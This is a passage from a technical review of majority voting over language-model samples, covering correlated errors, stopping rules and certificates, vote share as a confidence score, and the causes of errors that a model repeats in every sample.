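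Under these premises, larger groups do better, but their accuracy generally stops short of 100%. It approaches the probability that the group faces a problem on which its members are more likely right than wrong. (Problems on which they are right exactly half the time count for half.)

Sampling from a language model fits this description closely, with the question and prompt as the problem. The mixture of 0.90 and 0.15 violates the tendency to competence, because the model has a 0.15 chance of being correct on 40 questions and a 0.85 chance on none. Majority-vote accuracy on this mixture rises a little and then falls back as votes are added. The mixture of 0.75 and 0.15 also violates the condition, but its accuracy still improves, so the condition is sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

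### A committee model with one shared factor

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put common causes into a model with a single shared factor. Each voter i on a question has a hidden score

Z_i = √r · W + √(1 − r) · ε_i

W and all the ε_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All voters on a question share the same W, but each has its own ε_i. Voter i is correct if Z_i falls below a cutoff, chosen so that each voter is right with probability p overall. A high W makes the question harder for every voter.

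The latent correlation r is the correlation between voters' hidden scores, and it differs from ρ, the correlation between their votes. For voters who are right half the time, r = 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 1/3.

As the committee grows, the individual terms average out but W does not, and the majority's error rate approaches a floor:

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The floor is the probability that W is high enough to push every voter's chance of being right below one half. As in the mixtures above, this is the proportion of questions on which the wrong answer would win a vote with unlimited voters. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the floor is 4.3% at r = 0.24, 11.7% at r = 0.5 and 18.1% at r = 0.85, compared with a single voter's error rate of 20%.

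Li and Hai use the model to choose voting thresholds for approving or rejecting something, such as a piece of code. A committee of n voters approves if at least k of them do. Raising k lets through less bad code but rejects more good code. The best threshold depends on how common bad code is and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and it rises as false approvals become more harmful.

A strict voting threshold gives less protection when voters' errors are correlated. Suppose each of five voters approves bad code with probability 0.25, and code passes only if all five approve it. Independent voters would let through about 0.1% of bad code, but voters with a latent correlation of 0.5 would let through about 4%.

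Unanimity can be weaker evidence than near-unanimity. Li and Hai give the example of nine voters who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, but whose votes are more strongly correlated on the bad items. In this case, nine approvals favour "good" less than eight do. Shared mistakes tend to affect all nine voters, so bad items make up a larger share of the items with nine approvals than of those with eight.

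Li and Hai tested 28 language models on four tasks: checking a claim against evidence, finding a planted arithmetic error in a solution, reviewing code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model judged 1,557 items four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, giving 174,384 votes. Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations on half the items, then predicted committee losses on the other half. Loss is the rate of rejecting good items plus a weighted rate of approving bad ones.

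A version with separate correlations for each pair of models explained 96.7% of the variation in loss across committees and thresholds, compared with 84.0% for a version that assumed independence. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (multiplied by 100). Choosing thresholds by cost while assuming independence lowered it to 52.50, and accounting for correlation lowered it further to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, and the rest from accounting for correlation.

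Different models made correlated errors, but repeated samples of one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 before scaling. Since samples are independent given the item, the model almost always gave the same verdict each time it saw an item. Li and Hai had turned reasoning off and asked for one-word verdicts, which left little room for variation. Voting helps much more with written chains of reasoning, as Wang and colleagues found, so this result doesn't apply to self-consistency decoding in general.

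### Certificates that the vote has found the modal answer

If the vote converges to the modal answer, a developer may want to know when there are enough samples to identify it. Developers often check the votes during sampling and stop once one answer seems far enough ahead. An ordinary significance test is unreliable when repeated after every sample, because each check is another chance to mistake a lucky run for a real lead.

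Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's solution, the Martingale Majority Certificate, works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the leading answer against the runner-up. The gambler's money grows by half whenever a new sample gives the leader, halves whenever it gives the runner-up, and otherwise stays the same. If the leader is no more probable than the runner-up, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. Ten votes to one bring the gambler to $28.83, which is enough to reject a tie at the 5% level, but nine to one bring only $19.22, which falls just short.

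The certificate also includes a similar bet on the leader against all answers other than the runner-up combined. Sampling stops once both bets have succeeded. The probability of wrongly certifying an answer is at most the level the developer chose, no matter when sampling stops.

The rule was tested on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 samples per problem and an error level of 10%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it used an average of 74.9 samples, and the vote was correct on 62.2% of the problems, the same share as with all 100 samples.

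The bet against all the other answers makes the rule strict when votes are widely spread. With 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for each of seven rivals, the leader faces a combined 0.6 from the six answers other than the runner-up, so at the 5% level the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying it. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid this problem with a method that tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the unique mode. The method compares that answer with its closest rival, then checks that its probability is higher than any unseen answer's could be. After 40 samples at the 5% level, an unseen answer could have a probability of at most about 14%. The method can therefore certify leaders with only 20% or 30% of the votes.

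Ota and colleagues motivate the method with emergency-room triage, where a model's score could determine how soon a patient sees a doctor. They call their certificate "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If the model consistently underestimates the urgency of some kind of case, the method will certify the low score with more confidence as it draws more samples. The calculation uses only the model's answers, and the pattern of votes is the same whether the model gives a true answer or a false one 80% of the time.

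In Li and Long's tests on MATH-500 with nine samples per problem, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one (a false mode) on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of problems, respectively.

A developer needs questions with known answers to certify anything about correctness. Li and Long use such questions to certify a voting procedure's error rate, and their certificate remains valid if the developer compares several numbers of votes and keeps the best one. Ordinary error bars don't account for that choice. In repeated random splits of Li and Long's data, error bars that should have been too low 5% of the time were too low up to 22.5% of the time.

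The stronger guarantee comes with a loose bound. On 659 problems from GSM8K, gpt-4.1-mini with five votes had an error rate of 3.9%, and the certified upper limit on the true rate was 10.9%. On 250 problems from MATH-500, the observed rate was 28.0% and the limit was 47.0%. These limits apply to the average over new questions from the same source, so a user can't tell from them which of the winning answers are wrong.

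## Vote share as an estimate of confidence

A certificate can put an upper limit on how often a voting procedure errs, but a developer also has to decide what to do with each answer. The developer needs a score for each answer to do this, and vote share is the obvious candidate. How well it works depends on what the score is used for.

An editor with time to check 20 answers out of 100 wants the 20 most likely to be wrong. She needs only the order of the scores, which AUROC measures. A score presented as a probability also has to be calibrated. Developers also use scores to decide, for example, whether to accept an answer, decline to answer, draw more samples or pass the question to another model. The score then has to be accurate near the point where the decision changes, and the alternative has to be better than accepting the answer.

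Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $4. Accepting an answer breaks even when its probability of being correct is 0.8, so a developer who treats vote shares as probabilities will accept every answer with a share of at least 0.8. If only 52% of those answers are correct, she loses an average of $1.40 on each one. With an answer key for some of her questions, she could measure this accuracy and treat such shares as a probability of 0.52 instead. That would make the estimate more accurate, but it wouldn't help her tell which of those answers are correct.

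### Ding's audit of 265,000 samples

The 52% figure comes from Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. For an assignment, 53 students on a graduate-level computer science course (the paper calls them runners) sampled OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. Each student made one of three comparisons: the small nano version against the mid-sized mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini against the full gpt-4.1. Each student used 25 questions from GPQA Diamond and 25 from AIME, and drew 50 samples per question under both conditions at a temperature of 1. That makes 5,300 entries of 50 samples each, covering 394 different questions. The students' questions overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students sampled each question under the same condition.

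Ding compared vote share with whether the plurality answer was correct, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they match. It was positive in all 12 combinations of condition and benchmark, from 0.20 for gpt-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for mini on AIME. The paper calls these correlations weak, but a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1 even for a perfect signal. If q is the fraction of correct answers and no vote shares are tied, it converts to

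AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / √(12q(1 − q))

where ρ is now the rank correlation. The two extremes become 0.62 and 0.87, and ties make the true values somewhat lower. So vote share ranked mini's AIME answers fairly well, and ranked gpt-4.1's GPQA answers only a little better than chance.

These are the results on GPQA:

| Model and prompt | Mean vote share | Plurality answer correct, % | Expected calibration error | Entries with vote share of at least 0.8, % | Wrong answers among those, % |
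|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.76 | 40 | 0.36 | 50 | 50 |
| mini, compared with nano | 0.83 | 51 | 0.33 | 67 | 43 |
| mini, compared with chain of thought | 0.80 | 52 | 0.30 | 59 | 39 |
| mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58 | 0.22 | 59 | 28 |
| mini, compared with gpt-4.1 | 0.82 | 52 | 0.30 | 62 | 36 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48 | 0.41 | 77 | 48 |

Samples from the full gpt-4.1 agreed with each other the most, but the model was no more accurate than mini and was the worst calibrated. Discarding its answers with a vote share below 0.8 would remove 23% of them and cut the error rate only from 52% to 48%. For mini with chain of thought, the same rule would remove 41% of the answers and cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

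The design has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded which version of each model they used, or when. Some GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, which makes confident answers seem wrong more often than they are. Ding chose the two main comparisons after seeing earlier analyses. On multiple-choice questions, part of the agreement comes from the model's bias toward certain option positions.

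To deal with the missing versions, Ding reran the comparison of mini and gpt-4.1 with logged versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Both models answered 48% correctly. gpt-4.1 had a mean vote share of 0.89 and a calibration error of 0.41, compared with 0.82 and 0.34 for mini. With so few questions, the gap in calibration could be due to chance, but gpt-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more often without being more accurate.

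### Newer models

Ding's paper calls gpt-4.1 a frontier model, but the logged version dates from April 2025. The paper also includes a small check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, had a mean vote share of 0.94 and was right on 58% of the questions, while the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%. Among answers with a share of at least 0.8, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The pattern resembles the one for gpt-4.1, but the check is exploratory because the temperature could not be controlled.

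Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, sent 1,700 multiple-choice questions on graduate subjects and law to six newer models. They sent each question eight times with the options in the same order and requested low reasoning effort. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on 82.0% of the questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 83.0%. GPT-6.1-sol's first answer was right on about 71.5% of the questions. Even if it gave all of those correct answers unanimously, at least about 13% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

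Perfect agreement between samples can give no information about whether an answer is correct. Song and colleagues also tested models that choose from a list of options by giving each a probability. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, repeated its choice on every question and was wrong on 52% of them. The researchers always took its most probable option, much like greedy decoding, so repeating a question couldn't show how uncertain the model was.

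Unanimity was a stronger sign of a correct answer in other tests. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested several models on 93 questions about contracts. Sonnet was right on 70 of the 76 questions (92%) where it gave the same answer twelve times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 66 of 77 (86%).

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 five times on each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions. The first answer was right 97.3% of the time, and the majority vote corrected 18 errors without introducing any. All 18 were among the roughly 75 questions with some disagreement, so the first answer was wrong on at least 24% of those questions and at most about 1% of the unanimous ones. A vote share of 1.0 was therefore strong evidence on that test, where the model was nearly always right, but much weaker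 evidence on Song's harder questions.

### Lucky guesses and the ceiling on AUROC

On a multiple-choice test, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and no score that comes from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out how far this limits AUROC. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. Assume that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

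a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Under this assumption, the wrong answer in any pair that AUROC compares is always a guess. The correct answer comes from knowledge with probability K/a, and a perfect score would then put the pair in the right order. Otherwise it is a lucky guess, and any score does no better than a coin toss. The ceiling is therefore

highest AUROC = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

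Google's Gemma-3-12B answered GPQA Diamond questions correctly in 38.6% of its readable samples. That gives K = 0.136/0.75 = 0.181, so 47% of its correct answers came from knowledge and 53% from luck. The AUROC ceiling is 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735. Its vote shares had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks nearly useless compared with 1 but mediocre compared with 0.735.

The ceiling matters much less with more options or a more accurate model. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, the same model had a ceiling of 0.980 and an AUROC of 0.867. A model that is right 48% of the time on four-option questions has a ceiling of 0.82, so lucky guesses explain only part of gpt-4.1's poor result on GPQA.

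Althoubi found that eight models on two benchmarks all stayed at least 0.094 below their ceilings, and argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling. That is true if the model can rule out some options, but not if it favors wrong options over the right one. Suppose a model is always right on 40 of 100 four-option questions and spreads its samples evenly over the three wrong options on the other 60. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.75, but vote share would separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so the formula works better as a rough guide than as a strict limit.

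### Token probabilities, stated confidence and self-verification

Several other signals of confidence take less compute than vote share. Token probabilities measure how likely the model's text was under the model itself. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. In self-verification, often called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that token probabilities and stated confidence take about one ordinary run, while agreement takes one run per sample. Many services don't provide access to token probabilities.

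Ding compared three of these signals on 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for vote share, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The uncertainties are too large to rank the three signals reliably. Stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and three of 50 AIME questions.

A larger comparison comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Besides stated confidence and agreement between ten samples, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it begins to answer. They judged the signals by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence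 and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It splits into three parts:

Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + q(1 − q)

Here the calibration error is squared, and q is again the fraction of correct answers. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence. On the 842 test questions that had all three signals, the results were:

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
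|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error but the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones twice as well as stated confidence did. Stated confidence looked calibrated mainly because its values stayed close to the average accuracy. It also changed with how the prompt asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases, and for a choice between answering and passing. The highest correlation between any two of these formats was 0.25. The model stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but it passed in 26.8% of those when a wrong answer would lose it points.

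Larger models are better at stating their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.053 for a human tester and 0.169 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.41 for gpt-4.1's vote shares, because Ding used different questions, but they weaken the case for drawing many samples just to obtain a probability.

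It also matters where in the response a signal's probabilities are taken from. Althoubi measured entropy over the answer's tokens and found an average AUROC between 0.453 and 0.621, depending on the model, compared with 0.828 to 0.879 for entropy over eight sampled answers. Among the alternatives that need little compute, response length worked best, since models write more when a problem is hard. Its AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, and its performance fell more than that of the other signals when it was applied to new benchmarks.

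Confidence scores transfer between models better as rankings than as probabilities. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its AUROC was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a combination trained on Olmo itself, but its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. A cutoff that works for one model may therefore not suit another. On benchmarks that weren't used for training, the combination did no better than plain agreement.

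### Why a good ranking may not change the vote

Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to samples that seem to deserve more confidence improves the vote, and found no significant gain over the plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, which makes 280 combinations, with eight samples per question. Six methods used a single signal as the weight and the seventh used the trained combination. Without the correction, five tests passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance alone.

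The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.6 points on AIME, though the AIME result is more affected by chance because that test has far fewer questions.

A confidence score can have a high AUROC, which compares answers across different questions, without helping to choose among samples of one question. For example, a score that gives 0.9 to every sample of an easy question and 0.5 to every sample of a hard one could have a high AUROC, because most correct answers belong to easy questions. But weighting votes by that score wouldn't change the winner, because it multiplies all the votes on a question by the same number.

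Even when weights differ between samples, they rarely differ enough to change the winner. If seven samples say A and three say B, B wins only if its samples have more than 2.3 times the average weight of A's. Scores between 0.6 and 0.9 differ by a factor of at most 1.5, so they can change only close votes, where the signals behind the weights have the least information.

*NoisyCoconut* (2026) describes Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, a 2025 method that weights votes by the model's confidence and so needs fewer samples. This seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding, but the two may be compatible, because Althoubi always used eight samples and weights have more influence when there are only two or three votes. Althoubi also tested only weighting, not methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

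Ranking answers by vote share can also fail to help because the fallback model is no more accurate. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a more expensive model if the vote share is low. In Ding's simulation with the gpt-4.1 family, the best cascade based on vote share was right 36% of the time, compared with 34% for passing questions on at random and 40% for always using gpt-4.1-mini. The cascade sent the difficult questions to gpt-4.1, which was right only 33% of the time when it answered everything. A perfect router would have reached 44%.

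### Stopping when the samples agree

Agreement can also determine how many samples a question gets. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks the vote count after each sample to decide whether to stop. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the calculation. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the two leading answers, and θ the leader's true share of the votes between them. If every value of θ is equally likely before sampling, θ has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution given the votes. Sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold.

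With a threshold of 95%, four votes to none are enough, because the probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.969. Three to none gives only 0.938. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two. This rule is more lenient than Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's betting rule, which also accounts for the effect of repeated checking.

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, as described in *BARS* (2026), uses a simpler test. It stops sampling when the last few answers (for instance, three) are the same, then takes a plurality vote over all the answers so far. If that never happens, it votes after a fixed maximum number of samples. *BARS* itself adds the option of refusing to answer when the budget runs out without a clear leader.

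Other rules use more than the vote counts. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews one that adds token probabilities, one that trains a network to judge each chain of reasoning, and one that divides a shared budget among many questions according to how uncertain each still is. The extra signals take little compute compared with drawing another sample, but they have the same problems of access and transfer as when they are used as confidence scores.

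The number of samples the rule saves depends on how many would otherwise be drawn. In a simulation on his students' data, Ding found that stopping at consensus needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same error rate of 60.3%. For mini with chain of thought, the saving was 82%. But few developers would draw 50 samples, since most of the benefit of voting comes from the first five or ten, as Wang and colleagues found. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that stopping after two samples instead of five reduces sampling by a factor of 2.5 at most. Skipping the vote on questions that don't need it would save more.

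Early stopping makes vote share less useful as a confidence score, however. If sampling stops after four matching answers, the vote share is 1.0. But a model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time will give it four times in a row at the start on 24% of such questions, and with 50 samples those questions would have ended up near 0.7. A developer who wants to use fewer samples and still have a confidence score therefore has to check accuracy separately for each stopping point.

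## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

A high-agreement error is a wrong answer that all or nearly all of a model's samples give. Voting can't correct such an error, and a confidence score based on agreement ranks it alongside the model's most reliable answers. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but some wrong answers still appear in every one of 50 samples.

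### How common they are

Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors strictly. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent only if all 16 answers matched by mutual entailment. They counted every other error as inconsistent.

The number of samples that agree depends on the temperature. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all of 15 samples give it rises from about 4% to 40%.

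Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA and SciQ in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while high-agreement errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Any method that looks for disagreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of a big model's errors than of a small model's.

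Unanimity can be stronger evidence of correctness in a larger model even when unanimous errors make up a larger share of its errors. For example, a hypothetical small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 40 of them unanimously, and makes 10 unanimous errors and 30 scattered ones. A larger model answers 80 correctly, 70 of them unanimously, and makes 10 errors of each kind. Unanimous errors rise from a quarter of all errors to half, but a unanimous answer is correct 87.5% of the time in the larger model, compared with 80% in the small one.

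Newer models show a similar mixture. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They gave each model the original question and three altered versions, such as a rewording or a translation, and computed a consistency score from the four answers. This measures agreement across different prompts, not across repeated samples of one prompt. About 90% of the results had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Higher consistency therefore went with a lower error rate, but 60% of all the errors were in the high-consistency group.

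The researchers infer that few consistent errors are borderline, because the number of these errors hardly changed when they raised the cutoff from 0.6 to 1.0. But four answers can produce only a few different scores. If the score uses the usual scaling of entropy, a set in which one answer differs from the other three scores about 0.6, so every higher cutoff accepts almost the same sets of answers.

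### What the detection results measure

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues compared how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error:

| Signal | AUROC, scattered errors | AUROC, high-agreement errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The definition of a high-agreement error almost guarantees the 0.46. These errors have no spread, so their semantic entropy is zero. No correct answer can have a lower entropy than that, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. If a fraction u of the correct answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is u/2, and 0.46 would mean that about 92% of them were. (Two of the eight combinations of model and question set came out slightly above 0.5, presumably because the entropy calculation used ten samples rather than the 15 that defined the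 errors.) Selection also partly explains the 0.88, since every scattered error has at least one dissenting answer. Token probabilities have a milder form of the same problem, because an answer that comes up 15 times in a row usually has a high probability.

The results for P(True) and the probe, which reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer, are more informative because neither signal counts samples. Across the eight combinations, P(True) had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 lower on high-agreement errors than on scattered ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.14 lower, even though Tan and colleagues trained it on examples of high-agreement errors. Both results suggest that these errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

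A model may also be too lenient when checking its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. The researchers hid which model had written each answer and controlled for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each error was.

### Recurrence across users and providers

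Some high-agreement errors recur when different people ask the same question, so they probably don't come only from one person's prompt or an unlucky batch of samples. In the student data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, several students often sampled the same question with their own prompts. Ding counted a result as confidently wrong if the vote share was at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the samples were correct. With gpt-4.1 on GPQA, 50% of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one student, and 28% were for every student who ran them. With gpt-4.1-mini and chain of thought, 8% were confidently wrong for every student who ran them. On two questions, every student got the same wrong option, even with different models.

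The 28% overstates how well the errors survive a change of prompt, because "every student" is an easy condition to meet when only one or two students ran a question. On AIME, many of the confident errors did not involve a consistent wrong number, and often the software couldn't read an answer.

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found repeated errors in a different task, planning a sequence of software tools. It examined tasks on which a wrong plan had outvoted a correct candidate. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a separate run on 24 of 25 such tasks. GPT-4o-mini's errors depended more on how the system produced the candidate plans. When independent samples replaced a tree search, the same wrong plan won on only 5 of 22 tasks.

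Ding also compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). The expected rate was 31%, given how often each model chose each wrong option. For Sonnet 4.6 the observed rate was 71%, compared with an expected 38%. For Opus 4.7 the rates were 50% and 27%, but with only 12 shared errors that difference could be chance. All four models missed the same six questions. Similar training data could explain the pattern, but so could faulty questions.

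### Misconceptions in the training text

Tan and colleagues suggest that models may repeat misconceptions that are common in their training data, though they didn't test this. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans had the same idea in 2021 when they published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people would answer with a popular falsehood. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models imitating their training text more closely, including the false parts. However, they had used the largest version of GPT-3 to filter many of the questions for difficulty, which put that model at a disadvantage.

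More recent evidence is indirect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions. A convincing but badly written option would have the same effect. To show that a misconception caused an error, researchers would have to trace it to the training text, or change that text and see whether the error went away.

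### Preference for well-known options

A model might also choose a wrong answer because the name is familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. They built several versions of each question with the same correct answer and different wrong options. These are some of the results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer:

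| Model | Random wrong options, % correct | Wrong options all more popular than the answer, % correct | Wrong options all less popular, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |

The three smaller models were almost equally accurate with popular and random wrong options. The two commercial models were less accurate with the popular ones, by 7.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

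Abdallah and colleagues rely more on other figures, which are less convincing. On the version with popular wrong options, they report a strong negative correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option. They also report that, on questions the model had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of its errors went to an option more popular than the correct one. But every wrong option in that version is more popular than the correct one, so any error would count. Their finding that the bias doesn't shrink in larger models is based on the same correlation.

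The correction method, which marks down popular options, raised eight models' accuracy on this version by an average of 27.6 points. Always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on that version.

The experiment also recorded only each model's most probable option, without repeated sampling. The average probability of the chosen option was between 0.54 and 0.59, and at that probability ten samples would almost never all agree. Popularity may therefore explain which wrong answer a model prefers, but not why it repeats that answer every time.

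### Option position

To test how much agreement comes from a preference for certain option positions, Ding used 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer in each position 12 times. He drew 50 samples per question with the original order of options and again with two random orders. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, and gpt-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

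A bias against option D can't explain the loss of accuracy by itself, because the correct answers were evenly spread over the four positions in the original order. Accuracy may have been higher in the original order because the training data included the questions in that order, or the loss may be partly chance, since the uncertainty ranges for mini overlap. The evidence that answers changed with the order is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. Fifty matching samples under one order often meant only that the model would choose that option in that order.

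The position of the answer options doesn't explain every error that a model repeats in nearly all samples. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave gpt-4o nine reading questions without their passages, asking each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Evaluators can remove much of the position effect by shuffling the options before each sample and counting votes by content instead of letter. Errors that depend on position will then spread across different options, and the vote share will reflect the uncertainty.

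### A shortcut that every chain takes

Samples that use different words can still contain the same reasoning error. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All 20 samples recommended walking, even at a temperature of 0.7. Most of the wrong answers in the study treated the question as one about distance.

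The model had the necessary knowledge. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected its answer in 19 of the 20 samples. Telling the model in advance that the car was parked at home, along with other details about the user, produced only 6 correct answers in 20. A different prompt, which had the model write down the situation and the task before answering, produced 17. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

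This small pilot used one model and one question, but it shows how samples can agree strongly without the model having any false belief. Each chain is sampled separately, but the question's wording makes the same opening step likely in nearly all of them, and the rest of the text follows from that step.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions in which numbers and procedures distract from an impossible plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, noticing the problem and rejecting the plan on 54.8% of the questions. Eight models did so on fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues kept questions that had made a strong model fail, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. They also didn't measure whether repeated samples agreed.

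A familiar puzzle can work as a shortcut in the same way. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions written like riddles but with no trick. In 49.7% of trials, the models looked for a clever interpretation anyway. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit problem in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

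### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Some answers that look like high-agreement errors are correct. If a question asks how tall a tower is and the answer key includes the antenna, a model that always leaves it out will give the same height every time and be marked wrong. Bradley's reading questions have a related weakness, because the right answer can depend on a passage the model never saw.

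Bradley also looked at the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of those, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. This is agreement between models, but when a key is wrong, samples from any model that reliably finds the true answer will also agree on an answer that is marked wrong. The doubtful keys among Ding's GPQA questions may have had the same effect.

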